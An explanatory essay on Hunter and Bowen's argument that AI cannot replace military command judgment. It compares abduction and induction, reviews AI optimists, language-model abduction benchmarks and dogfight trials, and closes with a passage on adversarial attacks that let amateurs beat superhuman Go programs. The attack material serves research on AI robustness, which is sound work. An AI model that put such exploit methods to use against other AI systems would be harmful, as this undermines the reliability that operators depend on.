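# Cameron Hunter on why artificial intelligence will not replace military command judgment

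## Who is Cameron Hunter, and what question did he and Bleddyn Bowen take up?

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that artificial intelligence cannot replace a military commander's judgment, because war demands a kind of reasoning that machine learning does not carry out. Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Hunter and Bowen add that more data and computing power will not solve the problem.

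Hunter is a scholar of international politics who works on nuclear weapons, outer space and the politics of technology. His doctorate at the University of Bristol was on American responses to China's "rise" in space (the quotation marks are his). He also held a fellowship at the Library of Congress and taught politics at Bristol and Leicester, according to the Third Nuclear Age project's profile *Dr Cameron Hunter*. He was a research associate on that project, at the University of Leicester, while he and Bowen wrote about AI. He has since moved to the University of Copenhagen, whose *RITUAL DETERRENCE* page lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow on a project due to run until 2027.

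### What Hunter's other work shares with the article

None of these posts is in computer science, and AI is something of a side topic in Hunter's publications. He keeps returning to the expectations that people attach to weapons and machines. On The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, he says he is interested in how the politics of space technology "intersect with nuclear weapons".

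Hunter's essay on Bernard Brodie, one of the first Americans to think through what nuclear weapons meant for strategy, came out in December 2022, while the AI article was under review. Third Nuclear Age's *Cameron Hunter features in NATO Defense College’s nuclear strategy publication* (2022) explains that Hunter went back to Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) for its insights into technology, speed and precision, and linking sensor data with interceptors. Speed and linked data are also the main selling points of AI in a military headquarters. Hunter and Bowen cite the US Department of Defense's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors of all the American services in one network.

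Hunter and five colleagues take a wider view in their book, *The Global Third Nuclear Age* (Futter, Castelli and colleagues, 2025). They describe a new and possibly more dangerous nuclear era, which they attribute to changes in technology, geopolitics and the norms around nuclear weapons. They expect conflict between four camps: "Nuclear Traditionalists", "Technological Transformers", "Hedgers and Balancers" and "Activists and Protestors" (Third Nuclear Age, 2025). As these labels suggest, they treat enthusiasm for new technology as a contested political position. Hunter and Bowen take a similar attitude to the people they criticise in their article on AI, whose keywords include "technological determinism", the belief that technology drives history by itself.

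At Copenhagen, Hunter has studied deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by the threat of what would follow. When deterrence works, no attack happens, so the people who practise it have little evidence that it worked. The project's researchers look to ritual to explain how these practitioners make deterrence credible to themselves and others. CORDIS's *Ritual Action*, the European Union's record of the project, includes Hunter's 2026 article in *Global Studies Quarterly*, whose title mentions "Control, and Sacrifice" alongside nuclear deterrence. The article is about China's Rocket Force, the branch that operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles.

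In slides for an earlier talk, *Deterrence Theory and US-China Nuclear Practices*, Hunter (2025) argues that China and the United States share much of their deterrence theory. Both draw on Brodie and think that fear makes deterrence work. They differ in what their forces do to make the threat believable. China's Rocket Force crews take oaths and sing songs in which they offer their lives to the party-state, and they practise taking casualties. American forces rely more on routine readiness and leave more room for improvisation. In their nuclear wargames (simulated conflicts in which people make each side's decisions), they can rehearse mass death and even defeat. Hunter also recalls that a Chinese general refused an order at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and asks whether the same could happen again.

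A question like that is about loyalty and nerve, and counting missiles will not answer it. Hunter's outlook seems settled, since both here and in the AI article he treats war as something people do to each other for political reasons, with equipment secondary.

### The article and its question

Bowen is a theorist of strategy and of space power, the use of outer space for military and political ends. He wrote *War in Space* (2020) and *Original Sin* (2022). He was an associate professor at Leicester when the article appeared and is now at Durham University.

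Hunter and Bowen submitted their manuscript to the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on 3 November 2022. The journal accepted it in July 2023, put it online on 7 August and printed the 31-page paper in the first issue of 2024. It is free to read. The title plays on a song from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Pirates of Penzance*, in which the Major-General calls himself "the very model of a modern Major-General" and shows off his learning in everything except war. It also plays on the machine-learning sense of "model", the term for what engineers in that field build.

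Brian Weeden, whom Hunter and Bowen thank, introduced them to Erik Larson's *The Myth of AI*, which gave them the "initial spark" for the article. Larson, whom they describe as a former insider of the AI field, appears in nine of their 128 endnotes. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, appears in fourteen. The article combines a classical theory of war, on which Bowen in particular is a specialist, with an account of AI that owes a lot to one sceptical book. Readers therefore have more reason to check the account of AI than the theory of war.

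Hunter and Bowen argue against those they call military AI optimists, writers and officials who expect AI to assist or make command decisions. The optimist book they return to most often is Kenneth Payne's *I, Warbot* (2021). They ask whether machine learning could do a commander's job at all, or even help much with it. That question comes before the moral one of whether it would be right to let machines kill, which has a large literature that they cite in part. Their answer is a little less absolute than their title, since they write of AI's "limited utility" in command, which leaves room for some use.

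A command decision is a choice by someone with military authority about what a force should do. A captain who picks one of two bridges to attack makes one, and so does a general who decides to hold back an army for the spring. Recognising a tank in a photograph or predicting when a lorry's gearbox will fail may inform a command decision, but neither is one. Machine learning can therefore be very good at such tasks without contradicting Hunter and Bowen's claim.

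Commanders make decisions at different levels. Tactics is the use of forces in a fight, and strategy is the use of fighting, or the threat of it, for political ends. A commander makes a tactical decision when choosing how to take a bridge, and a strategic one when choosing whether to fight for it at all if the battle might bring a neighbouring country into the war. Many armed forces add an "operational" level between the two. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of one branch of machine learning, describes strategic decisions as serving large, long-term goals, and operational and tactical decisions as smaller, with effects that come sooner.

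Hunter and Bowen apply their claim to tactics as well as strategy. It would have been easier to defend keeping only strategy for humans and leaving tactics to machines, because a single fight looks more like a game, with a clear aim and a limited space. Adam Aycock and William Glenney, who wrote about AI and naval war in 2021, seem to lean toward this narrower position. They deny that the Go-playing program AlphaGo was doing either warfare or strategy, but Hunter and Bowen complain that they still credit AI with some tactical sense and are "not pessimistic enough".

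The disagreement has a long history. The same review divides military thought between Clausewitz, who stressed the psychology of war and saw tactics as an art, and his Swiss contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini, who brought it closer to a science. It places the German armed forces nearer to Clausewitz and the American ones nearer to Jomini. This division is rough, but it helps explain why a Clausewitzian might distrust a promise that any machine can calculate the right move.

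### Deduction, induction and abduction

The case against the optimists depends on distinguishing three kinds of inference. Suppose a brigade has listened for weeks to the radio network of an enemy division across a river, and at two in the morning the network goes silent.

The brigade's signals officer can start with a deduction, an inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Her receivers pick up every transmission on the division's known frequencies within thirty kilometres, and they are picking up nothing, so nobody within that range is transmitting on those frequencies. The deduction is valid, but it barely helps her, because her commander wants to know why the enemy has stopped talking.

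Induction is inference from observed cases to further cases or to a general pattern. Suppose the brigade's log records twenty earlier radio silences, and an attack followed sixteen of them within a day. The officer infers that an attack is likely by the next night, and might put the chance at around 80 per cent. A longer log would make the figure steadier, but it would help much less if tonight's silence were of a new kind, for example because the enemy had captured a copy of the log and knew how the brigade reacts when the radios stop.

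Abduction is inference from incomplete evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. The division may be about to attack, but it may also have withdrawn, lost its generators, or staged the silence to draw the brigade's reserves to the wrong crossing. The officer then remembers an afternoon report, which nobody had thought important, of lorries carrying drums of cable. If the enemy had discovered the eavesdropping and switched to field telephones, that would explain both the lorries and the silence. She adopts this as her working hypothesis and asks for a patrol to look for wire.

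Her reasoning follows this pattern: if H were true, E would be no surprise; E has happened; so H may be true. This is not a valid deduction, since E could have other causes. It also differs from reading a frequency off the log, which may have no entry for cable at all. But it does draw on experience, because an officer who had never heard of field telephones could not have suggested them. It is therefore fair to ask how cleanly abduction separates from induction, and much of Hunter and Bowen's case depends on the answer.

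The term also covers two different activities. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who brought it into modern logic, mainly meant coming up with a hypothesis. Philosophers now often use it for choosing the best of several existing hypotheses, which they also call inference to the best explanation. The signals officer does both. A machine might conceivably manage one and fail at the other, so it matters which one a test of AI measures.

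Diagnosis and detective work are the usual civilian examples of abduction. *Awareness*, a paper that touches on how people decide, describes abduction as reasoning from a few significant facts, whereas statistical methods need a large collection of data. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry*, a 2022 overview of expert systems and their successors, says abduction is broadly accepted as the most challenging kind of reasoning to implement in AI. Hunter and Bowen go further and hold that no amount of induction by a machine can substitute for abduction.

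### What "narrow AI" means here

Hunter and Bowen use "narrow AI" as another name for machine learning. They contrast it with "general" or "strong" AI, a machine with the all-round intelligence of a person, which they say exists only in science fiction. They add, citing Larson, that no known research programme could lead to it.

Most people call a system "narrow" if it does one kind of task, however its engineers built it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrow in this sense, although it relied on search and on chess knowledge that its makers had put in by hand. For most systems around in 2022, this meaning and Hunter and Bowen's gave much the same result, so treating them as one did little harm. Large language models, machine-learning systems trained on text that produce text, are narrow by Hunter and Bowen's definition because engineers build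 them by fitting a model to data. But they are not very narrow in the ordinary sense, since a single model can summarise a report, write software and discuss Clausewitz.

This is partly because the manuscript reached the journal less than four weeks before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought language models to a mass public. Most of the systems in the article's endnotes are older: chess and Go programs, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and the software that beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in 2020. But during revision Hunter and Bowen added material from 2023, including references to Palantir's AIP for Defense, which gives military users access to language models, and to a July paper on the problems that arise when generative models train on their own output.

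## Why do Hunter and Bowen say that AI cannot make command decisions?

Hunter and Bowen see a mismatch between the reasoning that commanders need and the reasoning that machine learning supplies. Their argument has five steps:

1. War confronts commanders with things they do not know, including some they cannot know.
2. Deciding in those conditions takes abduction, and also the judgment to see which kind of inference a situation calls for.
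3. Machine learning works by induction.
4. Induction cannot do the work of abduction.
5. More data or computing power therefore will not make AI fit for command, in tactics or in strategy.

A reader could accept everything Hunter and Bowen say about war and still reject their conclusion, because it also depends on their claims about machines, which are weaker.

### What a commander has to do

Hunter and Bowen support their claims about war mostly with Clausewitz. He warned that many of the reports a commander receives are contradictory, even more are false, and most are uncertain. Waiting for better reports also gives the enemy time to act. Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accidents, errors and fatigue that make simple things hard in war. Because of friction, even a commander who knew where every unit stood at noon could not say where they would all be at dusk. One column may take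 a wrong turning and another may get stuck behind a broken-down lorry, so that a four-hour march takes nine hours.

Clausewitz's good commander copes through *coup d'oeil* (French for "glance"), a quick grasp of a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long study. This looks a lot like abduction, since the commander forms an idea of what is happening from a few signs. Just after citing an encyclopedia entry on abduction, Hunter and Bowen cite a quotation from the papers of the politician John Wilson Croker, probably the Duke of Wellington's remark that war is largely a matter of guessing what lies on the other side of the hill.

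However, *coup d'oeil* may rely more on induction than it seems to. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders he interviewed in the 1980s seldom compared options and mostly recognised a situation as one of a familiar kind. If generals judge in the same way, they draw on years of past cases, and so differ less sharply from a machine trained on past cases.

Hunter and Bowen say that command also requires judgment, which none of the three kinds of inference provides. The Daily Beast's *The Military's Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun* quotes them as saying that command takes several kinds of inference and "the good judgment to know when to use each one", whereas narrow AI "can only calculate". The signals officer listening to the silent radio network could put the chance of an attack at about 80 per cent from her log. But nothing in the log indicated that she might need to set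 it aside that night and think about lorries and cable, so deciding to do so took judgment in Hunter and Bowen's sense.

Hunter and Bowen apply their argument to small fights as well as whole wars. They say AI will remain a "halfwit tactician" because tactics requires thought and the same kind of logic as strategy. Learning to play chess well does not teach a program how to storm a small fortified position.

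### Hume, Larson and the limits of induction

Hunter and Bowen base their claims about machines on the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone cannot justify it, because the idea that nature might change involves no contradiction. Pointing to experience does not help, since anyone who argues that induction will keep working because it has worked so far is already relying on induction.

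In practice, a model fitted to past cases is reliable only as far as new cases resemble them, and in war the enemy has good reason to make sure they don't. Data can also leave out what matters. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, from the US Marine Corps University, retells an apocryphal story about officials who fed a computer all their figures on the Vietnam War, asked when they would win, and got back a card that read "You won in 1965."

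But Hume's problem applies to people as well as machines. A human commander who expects her guns to fire tomorrow because they fired today can't justify that inference any better than a machine can. Abduction comes with no guarantee either, since all the explanations she considers may be wrong. So Hume's problem doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines. The narrower point about new cases that differ from old ones supports Hunter and Bowen's argument better, but they would still need to show that people handle such cases in a way that machines cannot.

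Hunter and Bowen rely here on Larson, who argues in his 2021 book that deduction, induction and abduction are distinct, that no combination of the first two produces abduction, and that nobody knows how to program it. They cite him in nine endnotes, four of them within a run of eleven on machine learning and induction. They make the same point in their abstract, where they write that the two forms of logic "are not interchangeable".

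This is right as a point about logic, because a longer radio log would still not explain the silence. But the conclusion about AI depends on a stronger claim, that a machine built by induction can never produce an explanation. Larson's evidence for this is mainly that nobody had managed it by 2021, which was a good reason to doubt the systems of that time but is a much weaker reason to rule out later ones.

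### Doubts about AI as an adviser

Many other scholars want to keep humans in command but don't go as far as Hunter and Bowen. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a cheap source of prediction. They define prediction as filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank or when an engine will fail. They define judgment as deciding what matters, such as how much risk to civilians a target is worth. Prediction and judgment are used together, so cheaper prediction makes good judgment more valuable, much as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. An army that buys AI will therefore rely more on its people.

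Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI works best where data are good and goals are clear, and they warn that war often lacks both. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) attributes this to institutions, arguing that commercial AI succeeds in orderly surroundings that may be missing in war. This limit can vary from place to place, so even in wartime AI might suit a well-run supply depot but not a nearby headquarters.

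Hunter and Bowen borrow from Goldfarb and Lindsay, citing with approval their doubts about the program that beat an F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. The program had adapted so closely to complexity that a simpler threat fooled it. But "judgment" has a different meaning in each argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay can let a machine estimate what is on the other side of the hill and leave a human to decide what to do about it. On Hunter and Bowen's premises, that estimate already requires abduction, so a machine would have trouble even before questions of value arise.

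James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, agrees more with Hunter and Bowen. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he argues that AI cannot reliably complement, let alone replace, people in understanding a strategic situation, and he too points to the limits of inductive machines. (The OODA loop is the American pilot John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) In his later book *The AI Commander*, however, he wants people and AI to work in "centaur" teams, as William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College explain in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*. People would bring abduction and the ability to reflect on their own thinking.

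Hunter and Bowen doubt that AI can make command decisions or advise on them. They say that "rounded advice" on a command decision takes the same mix of inferences as the decision itself, and they write of "AI commanders or advisors" together. Their doubt about advisers has some merit. An adviser that cannot tell when its records are no longer a reliable guide will still give a figure such as 80 per cent when that figure is worthless, and a tired general may well act on it.

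Still, much good advice is narrow. A meteorologist on the staff gives a forecast and leaves the rest to others. Hunter and Bowen themselves accept some automation, and cite the Aegis system, which links a warship's sensors to its interceptors, as a useful application with clear rules. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another. For example, the category they call decision support includes software that assembles reports into a picture, software that ranks possible plans, and software that nominates targets. Hunter and Bowen would presumably object most to the last of these, since the topics listed for their interview on Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* include "Targeting things is a command decision". Their argument is much weaker against a tool that translates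 intercepted messages.

### A deduction from a trained system

If learning by induction limited a system to inductive outputs, no machine-learning system could produce a mathematical proof, because a proof is a deduction. In 2026, one produced a proof that solved a problem specialists had failed to solve for 17 years.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the problem in 2009. It can be pictured as a dial wired to many on-off switches. The dial's reading always stays between 0 and 1, and it is the sum of contributions from groups of at most *d* switches. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the reading varies appreciably across the settings, at least one switch has a noticeable effect by itself, however many switches there are. More exactly, its effect is at least some fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the reading. They showed that if the conjecture is true, a quantum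 computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data could not get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) set its research system to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted every step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof himself, but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had checked and understood it.

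The Anthropic model is a product of machine learning, and so "narrow AI" in Hunter and Bowen's sense. Yet the result holds for all polynomials and is not a generalisation from past ones. Similarly, a child can learn long division from worked examples and then divide numbers that appeared in none of them. Hunter and Bowen's argument conflates how a system learned with what kind of inference it can then produce.

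They might answer that Lean did the deducing and the model only guessed. Lean does follow rules that people wrote by hand, and Hunter and Bowen had already remarked that IBM's Watson used human-defined rules to guide its inductions. But mathematicians at MIT and Stanford followed the argument as a proof and wrote an exposition of it. And if the model was guessing, its guesses were intermediate claims that would make the theorem true. That sounds more like abduction than inferring from frequencies, so this answer would weaken their argument more than it would help it.

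The proof refutes the idea that trained systems can only do induction, but it gives little evidence of how well they would do in military command, where nobody can check the answer in advance. The conjecture stayed the same while the system worked on it, and nobody was trying to mislead the system. A bad attempt used some computing time, and Lean could reject it before anyone relied on it. A commander has no such checker. She may learn that she guessed wrong only after the brigade has crossed the river. Even if she wins, she cannot be sure her reasoning was sound, because the enemy may simply have blundered.

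### How well language models explain things

Several groups have now tested language models directly on abduction. In a common test, the model gets the beginning and end of a very short story and picks which of two middles better explains how the beginning led to the end. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) gives early scores of 68.9 per cent for a trained language model and 91.4 per cent for people.

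Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, ran eight newer language models on 27 sets of problems, including this one. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, picked the right middle 94 per cent of the time, though on a sample of only 50 stories. The test is also old and public, so some of the answers may have been in the training data. When the models had to write an explanation themselves, the scores fell sharply:

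| Test | Choosing an explanation | Writing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short stories (ART) | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| Everyday causes (e-CARE) | 82.8% | 47.5% |

These figures are averages across the systems tested. The gap matters for Hunter and Bowen's argument because Peirce mainly had the writing task in mind, and anyone wondering why a radio network has gone quiet also has to come up with an explanation. Some of the gap may come from the marking, however, because another language model compared each written explanation with a reference answer and could have marked a sensible but different one wrong.

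In the part of *AbductionBench* closest to military intelligence, a model must identify who was behind a cyberattack. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six rounds and names a culprit after each round. In 78.5 per cent of 400 runs, the model named the same culprit every time. Only seven runs started with a wrong answer and ended with the right one, and two did the reverse. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, finished at 44 per cent.

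This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants a language model on a general's staff, because an officer's problem is usually changing her mind in time. People are bad at this too. Until almost the start of the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence held on to its belief that Egypt would not attack, despite the troops massing at the Suez Canal. The numbers are also limited evidence, because none of the eight models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and for these multi-round tasks Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they could not turn it off.

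The evidence on whether more computing or more training would help is mixed. Asking models to write out their reasoning first helped when they had to chain facts together, and one small model rose from 13.3 to 68.0 per cent on a set of logic problems. It often hurt when they had to come up with an open-ended hypothesis, and GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent on a set of scientific ones. In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to propose better hypotheses without an answer key. They scored each set of hypotheses on whether it fitted the observations, predicted new ones and covered a range of possibilities. The training improved all three, and the models also did better on older tests of abduction. The *GEAR* problems, where a hypothesis can be a short computer program, are very different from war. But the result counts against Hunter and Bowen's claim that more computing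 or training will not help at all.

### Mechanism or performance

Hunter and Bowen's claim that AI cannot reason abductively might be about the machine's internal process or about its output. The available definitions don't settle which. Right after quoting Hunter and Bowen, Barry and Wilcox define abductive logic, in quotation marks, as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". This describes a situation more than a type of inference. Anything that decided well in that situation would seem to count as reasoning abductively, whatever its internal process.

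Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models produce text from learned associations and do no abduction. The output looks abductive because the models learned from human writing, which is full of explanations. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of more than 60 papers, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) caution that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean a model is genuinely inferring explanations.

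Even if Hunter and Bowen are right about how language models work, it doesn't follow that the models are useless in command. Suppose a model suggests that the enemy has switched to field telephones, and a patrol then finds the cable. The signals officer has what she needed, whether the model inferred this or repeated something from a retired officer's memoirs. To justify a warning to generals, Hunter and Bowen have to show that the way the models work leads to bad advice.

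Hunter and Bowen's best reply is that borrowing reasoning from people makes a difference in the most important cases. Borrowed reasoning works well when people have already reasoned about something similar and written it down. An enemy who wants surprise will look for a situation that nobody has written about, where the model may keep producing fluent explanations with no sound reasoning behind them. The models that stuck to their first culprit as the evidence mounted are consistent with this. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof fits less well, because it combined mathematicians' published ideas in a way that none of them had found.

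This reply is much more plausible than the claim that induction and abduction "are not interchangeable", but it is a different kind of claim. The prediction is that AI will do worse than experienced officers when a situation is new to both, and an experiment could test this.

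## What do Hunter and Bowen mean by "kitsch" visions of war?

Kitsch usually means art with easy, shallow appeal, such as a battle painting in which the uniforms are clean and nobody seems to be in pain. Hunter and Bowen use the word for the view that war is a problem with a right answer, which a fast enough machine could find and an army could then carry out. The Daily Beast quotes them saying that the idea of objectively "correct" choices in strategy "looks particularly kitsch", given how often wars have been decided by something unexpected or by something other than battle.

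The Tet Offensive of 1968 fits their complaint. American and South Vietnamese forces beat back the attackers almost everywhere, but the offensive helped convince Americans that they were not winning the war. A machine that measured success by battles won would have classified Tet as a victory for the American side.

Hunter and Bowen seem to use "kitsch" more as a jibe than as a technical term, and none of the endnotes in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* cites a theorist of kitsch. They also don't apply the word to every simulation of war. In one note, they accuse the optimists of being selective, since many manual wargames avoid the fixation on battle and take care to simulate friction.

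A similar critique of automated targeting, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), describes the resulting model of war as "ultimately premised on being entirely calculable" and suggests that the demand for efficiency may be a cover for institutional power. In their abstract, Hunter and Bowen say only that many leaders have a false view of AI and of war.

### What the optimists claim

Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who wrote *I, Warbot*, is less optimistic than Hunter and Bowen's label suggests. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said the field contained a lot of hype and "snake oil". But he found it "entirely plausible" that an autonomous system could take over at the operational level, where a commander coordinates separate fights and decides when to bring up reserves. He expected humans to stay involved in strategy for the rest of his life, because it raises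 questions such as what the enemy intends and how hard they will fight. He wanted a "firebreak" between the two levels where humans come in, but could not say where it should be.

In *Warbots*, a review of Payne's book, Salisbury (2021) sums up the lesson as AI for tactics, not strategy. Payne borrows three kinds of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Exploratory creativity searches a known space of possibilities, combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity changes the space itself. Salisbury explains that machines are excellent at exploratory creativity, only appear to manage the combinatorial kind and cannot manage the transformational kind.

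Payne therefore agrees with Hunter and Bowen about strategy, at least for the near future, but they disagree about whether machines can safely handle tactics. Hunter and Bowen complain that Payne calls some aspects of war "less bounded" and later treats war as a whole as unbounded. If war is unbounded, a small fight can have political consequences, as when a nervous crew fires on a car at a checkpoint and turns a town against the army. Payne also proposes a rule that a warbot should understand its commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. Working out what someone meant from a short order is a good example of abduction, so on Hunter and Bowen's premises no machine-learning system could follow this rule.

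Keith Dear, a Royal Air Force officer with a doctorate in experimental psychology, comes closer to the picture Hunter and Bowen mock. In five notes, they cite his 2019 *RUSI Journal* article on AI and decision-making. He titled a piece for the air force's journal *More Science, Less Art*. In Addington Word's *Artificial intelligence 'could be worth a thousand Napoleons' to the military* (2020), a repost of a newspaper article, Dear says that AI could make the world more stable by presenting "more of the truth about what is actually happening". He thinks more transparency should mean less uncertainty.

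That is true of some uncertainties. Better sensors can show where tanks are but not what the enemy intends to do with them, as Israel found in 1973. Dear does consider the enemy, however, and warns that AI could find and exploit predictable habits in a military's decision-making, and even in individual commanders.

Governments have been more cautious in their wording. The American AI strategy of 2018 proposes that AI generate options and help commanders explore them. Ben Wallace, then the British defence secretary, asks readers of his foreword to the British strategy of 2022 to imagine a soldier whose portable device recommends courses of action. Both documents describe machines that advise, so Hunter and Bowen's criticism applies to them only because the pair reject AI advisers as well as AI commanders.

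### Speed, a dogfight and a tank battle

Much of the enthusiasm for AI in command comes from Boyd's OODA loop. A fighter pilot who observes, orients, decides and acts faster than his opponent changes the situation before the opponent finishes reacting to the last change. After a few rounds, the slower pilot is responding to things that are no longer happening. Boyd's admirers extended the idea from pilots to whole armies, which easily leads to wanting computers to speed up command decisions.

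In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman (2022) quotes a US national commission on AI that expected the technology to "compress decision time frames from minutes to seconds". She objects that the commission treated every weakness of existing AI as a reason to invest more in it.

Hunter and Bowen call rapid computation "moot" as a selling point because computing is not what delays a commander. Their argument fits the case of the signals officer and her silent radio network. Faster software would have given her the 80 per cent figure sooner, but the patrol looking for cable would still have needed hours to walk there and back. The argument applies poorly to missile defence, where seconds matter and where Hunter and Bowen accept automation.

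Speed can also matter when the decisions are poor. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, asks on 80,000 Hours how an army should respond to a rival whose machines decide badly but faster. He fears a "flash war", like the stock-market crashes that trading programs have caused within minutes. Payne describes a RAND wargame in which players pretended that both sides had autonomous systems. Each side assumed the other's machines were more likely to escalate, so it tried to move first. Generals therefore have reasons to buy a fast machine even if it would command poorly, and Hunter and Bowen's argument doesn't address those reasons.

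The optimists' favourite demonstration is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. According to Coffee or Die, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in close-range combat. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then faced an Air National Guard pilot, call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. The Washington Examiner's *An algorithm for a wingman* reports that the program shot him down five times out of five.

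CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare* notes that a result this decisive leads some people to announce the end of an era. Hunter and Bowen also cite an article whose headline says the trial should "scare the Air Force straight". They object that the program had information it would not have in war. It knew what aircraft it faced, what counted as winning and exactly where its opponent was.

Part of this objection is out of date, because AI programs no longer dogfight only in simulators. In 2023 DARPA had them fly a modified F-16 against a crewed one. But neither the simulator trial nor this one tested command, because someone else had already decided whether to fight, whom to fight and why.

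An older example comes from a tank battle. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm in southern Iraq, an American cavalry troop under Captain H. R. McMaster ran into the Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. The troop destroyed 28 tanks in 23 minutes and lost none of its own vehicles. Researchers working for DARPA interviewed the soldiers, walked the battlefield and rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation that viewers could enter at any point in the battle and watch from any side.

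Optimists like the idea of turning battles into data. Real wars are rare, so a machine might learn from simulated ones. After their notes on 73 Easting, Hunter and Bowen cite a 2023 paper on generative models that train on their own output. Such models lose quality or variety unless they keep getting enough fresh data from the world. Hunter and Bowen seem to worry that a machine trained on simulations would learn the idea of war held by the people who built them.

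McMaster had orders to stop at 70 Easting, but he kept going because halting in the middle of the enemy position would have given the Iraqis time to recover. A replay shows his tanks crossing the line, but we know his reasons from what he said afterwards. The simulation was still useful to people with a good question. The political scientist Stephen Biddle used reruns of it to argue that American technology won by such a wide margin partly because the Iraqis had made basic mistakes, such as failing to post sentries far enough forward. No rerun could cover the end of the war, when much of the Republican Guard escaped and Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

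### How chess and Go programs choose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead. Suppose it is playing White and has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White a pawn up. After the second, Black would lose a queen with one careless reply, but the best reply leaves White a pawn down. The program judges each move by Black's best reply, so it plays the first. Deep Blue applied this rule many moves deep, examining up to 200 million positions a second. To score the positions where the search stopped, it used a formula that its engineers and a grandmaster had tuned.

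This does not work well in Go, where a player often has over 200 legal moves and nobody has managed to write a good scoring formula by hand. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned how to score positions. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both to decide which sequences of moves to explore further, and the program played the move it had explored most.

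Salisbury writes that such programs "probe every possible outcome", which is a common mistake. Chess and Go have too many positions for that, so the programs examine a tiny share of them and rely on their scoring for the rest. They also combine two kinds of inference. Looking ahead is deduction from the rules, while AlphaGo's networks generalise from past games. Hunter and Bowen acknowledge in a note that Deep Blue is an exception to their account of machine learning.

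Chess and Go leave out much of war. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change and both agree on what counts as winning. Pieces always move where the player intends, and players can start again. A commentary quoted in the American Go E-Journal observes that AlphaGo Zero learned by repetition and that "in nuclear conflict there is no iterative learning process", although its two writers went on to argue for giving AI a larger role.

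Some of these gaps are smaller than they were. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five act at the same time and cannot see the whole map. OpenAI's programs nevertheless beat the world champions in 2019. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, attributes their strength to speed, precision and coordination, even with their reactions delayed by 200 milliseconds to match those of humans. So hidden information is not an obstacle in itself. But Dota 2 has fixed rules and an agreed way to win, and the programs could practise it for the equivalent of thousands of years.

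### The Go program that lost to an amateur

Hunter and Bowen cite a February 2023 *Financial Times* report that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, without a computer's help during play. Pelrine used a trick that he and his colleagues had described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker lets the program build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring, which the program does not defend until it is too late. The trick also worked against other top programs, and a computer-trained attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched ten million steps before each move.

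A novice can learn to defend against this, so it looked easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three remedies:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training. The old attacker then failed, but a retrained one won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
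- Tseng and colleagues put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at a moderate level of search.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. The ring trick beat that one too.

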